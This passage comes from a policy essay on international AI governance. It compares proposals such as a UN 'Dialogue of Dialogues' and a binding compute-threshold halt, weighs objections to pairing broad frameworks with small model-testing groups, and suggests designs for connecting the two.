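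The UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026 produced a looser proposal, the "Dialogue of Dialogues", in which smaller coalitions would work on shared problems and the UN would connect them. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) supports the idea but says it cannot bind the United States or China. Costa Rica suggested a modest target for 2027 that included shared terms, comparable risk categories, compatible incident reports and test methods that work in several languages. This is the closest of these proposals to pairing a light-touch framework with small testing groups.

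#### A binding halt

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) reject a light-touch framework because they believe one reckless developer could endanger everyone. They estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause by the United States and China might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. Their agreement would therefore have to cover every country. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed.

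If the danger is as great as they think, nothing weaker would be enough. They concede that the political will does not exist and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

Their plan would also need a small technical group. They estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third every year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁵ operations today would need 10²⁴ in about two years, so somebody would have to keep revising the limit. They assign this work to a technical body under a council that the United States and China would at first run alone.

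| Proposal | Who would settle the details of testing | What it depends on most |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping institutions | Different groups for different tasks | Voluntary coordination |
| Central agency | The agency's own staff | Control of the supply of chips |
| Framework convention | Parties to a protocol | Protocols that do not take decades |
| UN roadmap | UN experts and national regulators | Negotiation in a forum meant for discussion |
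| Middle-power coalition | Countries that supply chips and equipment | American willingness to accept their conditions |
| Coalitions in the UN dialogue | Any willing group | Outsiders choosing to use the results |
| Binding halt | A technical body under an American–Chinese council | Political will that does not yet exist |

Nearly every proposal in the table leaves the details to a few specialists and gives everyone else some connection to their work. The proposals differ mainly on whether the broad framework should be binding and whether governments should build it before or after the small groups.

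### Objections to pairing

#### Clubs could harden blocs

Villalobos and Maas fear that two rival systems will emerge. The United States and its allies would run one, focusing on model safety without giving up their lead. China would support the other, for countries that felt excluded, with more emphasis on sharing AI's benefits. Pax Silica and the China-led World AI Cooperation Organization are already signs of this.

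Small testing groups did not create this rivalry and abolishing them would not end it, but members can make it worse by defining a technical group in political terms. NIST's wording about authoritarian influence, for example, gives China little reason to trust the Network's results. The rivalry could also ease for reasons unrelated to the groups' design. Kumar points out that many small groups in the Indo-Pacific grew out of competition between the United States and China, so they could lose much of their purpose if the two countries learned to manage it directly.

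#### Excluded states may reject rules they did not write

Brazil did not join the Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime until 2022, and India has never joined. Villalobos and Maas say this is partly because neither country had helped negotiate it. The UN adopted its own cybercrime convention in 2024.

Inviting states to join later may not be enough. About 140 countries belonged to the OECD and G20's forum on corporate tax, but many developing countries thought the rich members controlled it. In November 2023 they won a vote of 125 to 48 in a General Assembly committee to start work on a UN tax convention. Camelli and de Mooij cite the tension between the two processes as an example of parallel talks raising fears of duplication.

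Outsiders can accept a test result more easily than a rule. Brazil, for example, could act on a British warning about a software flaw without accepting any British rule. But if a group attaches penalties to its results, as Belfield would with chips and Ariga with procurement, outsiders would have good reason to demand a say in the test, as they would with a rule. A group that wants wide acceptance should therefore keep its findings separate from trade restrictions for as long as it can.

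#### Governments and companies may shop among forums

At least four international bodies have worked on AI standards, which according to Roberts and colleagues lets companies choose the one that suits them. Companies could choose testers in the same way. Suppose five institutes each have an independent 20 per cent chance of missing a dangerous fault. A developer that went to all five and published only the most favourable report would have a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting at least one report that missed the fault.

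Having several forums can also be useful. When REAIM could not bring in Russia, the Netherlands and South Korea took military AI to the General Assembly. Cihon and colleagues treat forum shopping as potentially helpful or harmful, depending on the circumstances. In testing, the harm comes mainly from hiding bad results. Institutes could prevent much of this by recording each test in a shared register before it starts and later publishing whether the model passed.

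#### Successful groups may grow until they stall

Kumar argues that small groups work because they exclude people, and that they lose this advantage as they expand. Leaders gave the G20 a larger role after the 2008 financial crisis to coordinate economic policy, and it now has working groups on subjects from health to AI. BRICS began with Brazil, Russia, India and China and has since added members. Its foreign ministers met in New Delhi in 2026 and could not agree on a joint statement, mainly because two newer members, Iran and the United Arab Emirates, disagreed about the war in their region.

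A calculation shows why this happens when every member has a veto. Suppose each pair of members has a 2 per cent chance of a quarrel serious enough to block a statement. Five members form 10 pairs, so the chance of at least one such quarrel is about 18 per cent. Ten members form 45 pairs, which raises the chance to about 60 per cent.

Testers can avoid some of this because they do not need to agree on everything. If Iran and the Emirates ran the same test on the same open model, they could publish different results and learn from the difference. Adding members also does less harm if the newcomers only use the results, as most of the recent members of the Common Criteria arrangement do with certificates. A testing group is more likely to stall if it takes on new subjects, such as trade or development aid, to please new members.

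#### The state that matters most may stay outside both

Pairing does not fully answer this objection. The United States has the leading developers and has turned against broad rules. According to Ariga, the American military aims, under a 2026 strategy, to deploy frontier models within 30 days of public release and accepts more risk for the sake of speed. Neither a UN declaration nor a group of European and Asian institutes could make the Pentagon wait for a test before deploying a model.

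A group could still test models that an absent country's companies had released, as the Americans did with DeepSeek's, and share the results. Several countries could also require tests before a company sold a model in their markets. Neither step would cover a model that a company used only internally, or a secret weapon. For those, the other countries would depend on direct talks with the absent country's government.

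### Connecting the two levels

Without deliberate coordination, broad frameworks and small groups may operate without regard to each other. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in a July 2026 discussion saw the same risk in AI governance generally. Governments could use five fairly simple designs to connect the frameworks and groups.

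| Design | Objection it answers | Cost to the small group |
|---|---|---|
| Open criteria for admission | Clubs harden blocs | Members cannot easily refuse a qualified rival |
| Duty to publish methods | Companies shop for an easy tester | Developers can prepare for the test |
| Observer seats | Excluded states reject rules they did not write | Slower meetings and a greater risk of leaks |
| Incident reports passed upward | The state that matters most may stay outside | Attackers may learn about a flaw |
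| Review date | Successful groups grow until they stall | Uncertainty for staff and long projects |

Under open criteria, institutes would join a small group by passing a test of competence rather than by invitation. An institute might have to get results close to a reference laboratory's on an open model, protect confidential material to a stated standard, and publish its methods. Members would never admit a rival to their most secret work on these terms, and they should say so. They could apply the criteria to an outer tier that compared results on open models and handled no secrets. A Chinese laboratory could then qualify in the same way as a Canadian one. AUKUS and similar military groups could hardly use open criteria at all.

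A duty to publish methods would have to exempt secret questions and dangerous techniques. A group testing a frontier model could publish the settings it used, its scoring rule and a few retired questions. Military groups could publish how they define a failure and how many trials they require in each kind of terrain, without saying how any weapon performed. Outsiders could then see whether one group's "pass" was much easier to get than another's.

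Observer seats would suit regional organisations, because few small countries can afford to attend every meeting. The Bennett School (2026) argues that ASEAN has more influence over AI governance than its technology alone would give it, because it convenes others. ASEAN and the African Union could each send an observer to comment on draft methods and propose tests that their members need. The observers would need to do this before the group settles the method, while their comments can still change it. The group could discuss secret material in separate sessions.

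Timing matters most for incident reports. Members of the smaller group could receive the technical details at once. Within a few days, a UN office could receive a short warning describing the kind of system affected and the steps that would reduce the danger. The group could release the details after a repair, or after a fixed period such as the 90 days that security researchers often give software companies. The US and Chinese governments could receive the warning even if neither belonged to the group, and either could send warnings of its own. Chatham House proposes that the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinate the wider dialogue. That office would need permanent staff to handle warnings, because annual meetings are too infrequent for responding to a cyberattack.

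With a review date, the group would end after, say, four years unless its members voted to renew it. They could commission an outside reviewer to count how many non-members had used the group's methods or acted on its warnings, and to ask small delegations whether the group had left them less time in the broad forum. If hardly any non-members had used its work, members could still keep the group for their own benefit, but they could no longer justify it as a service to everyone else.
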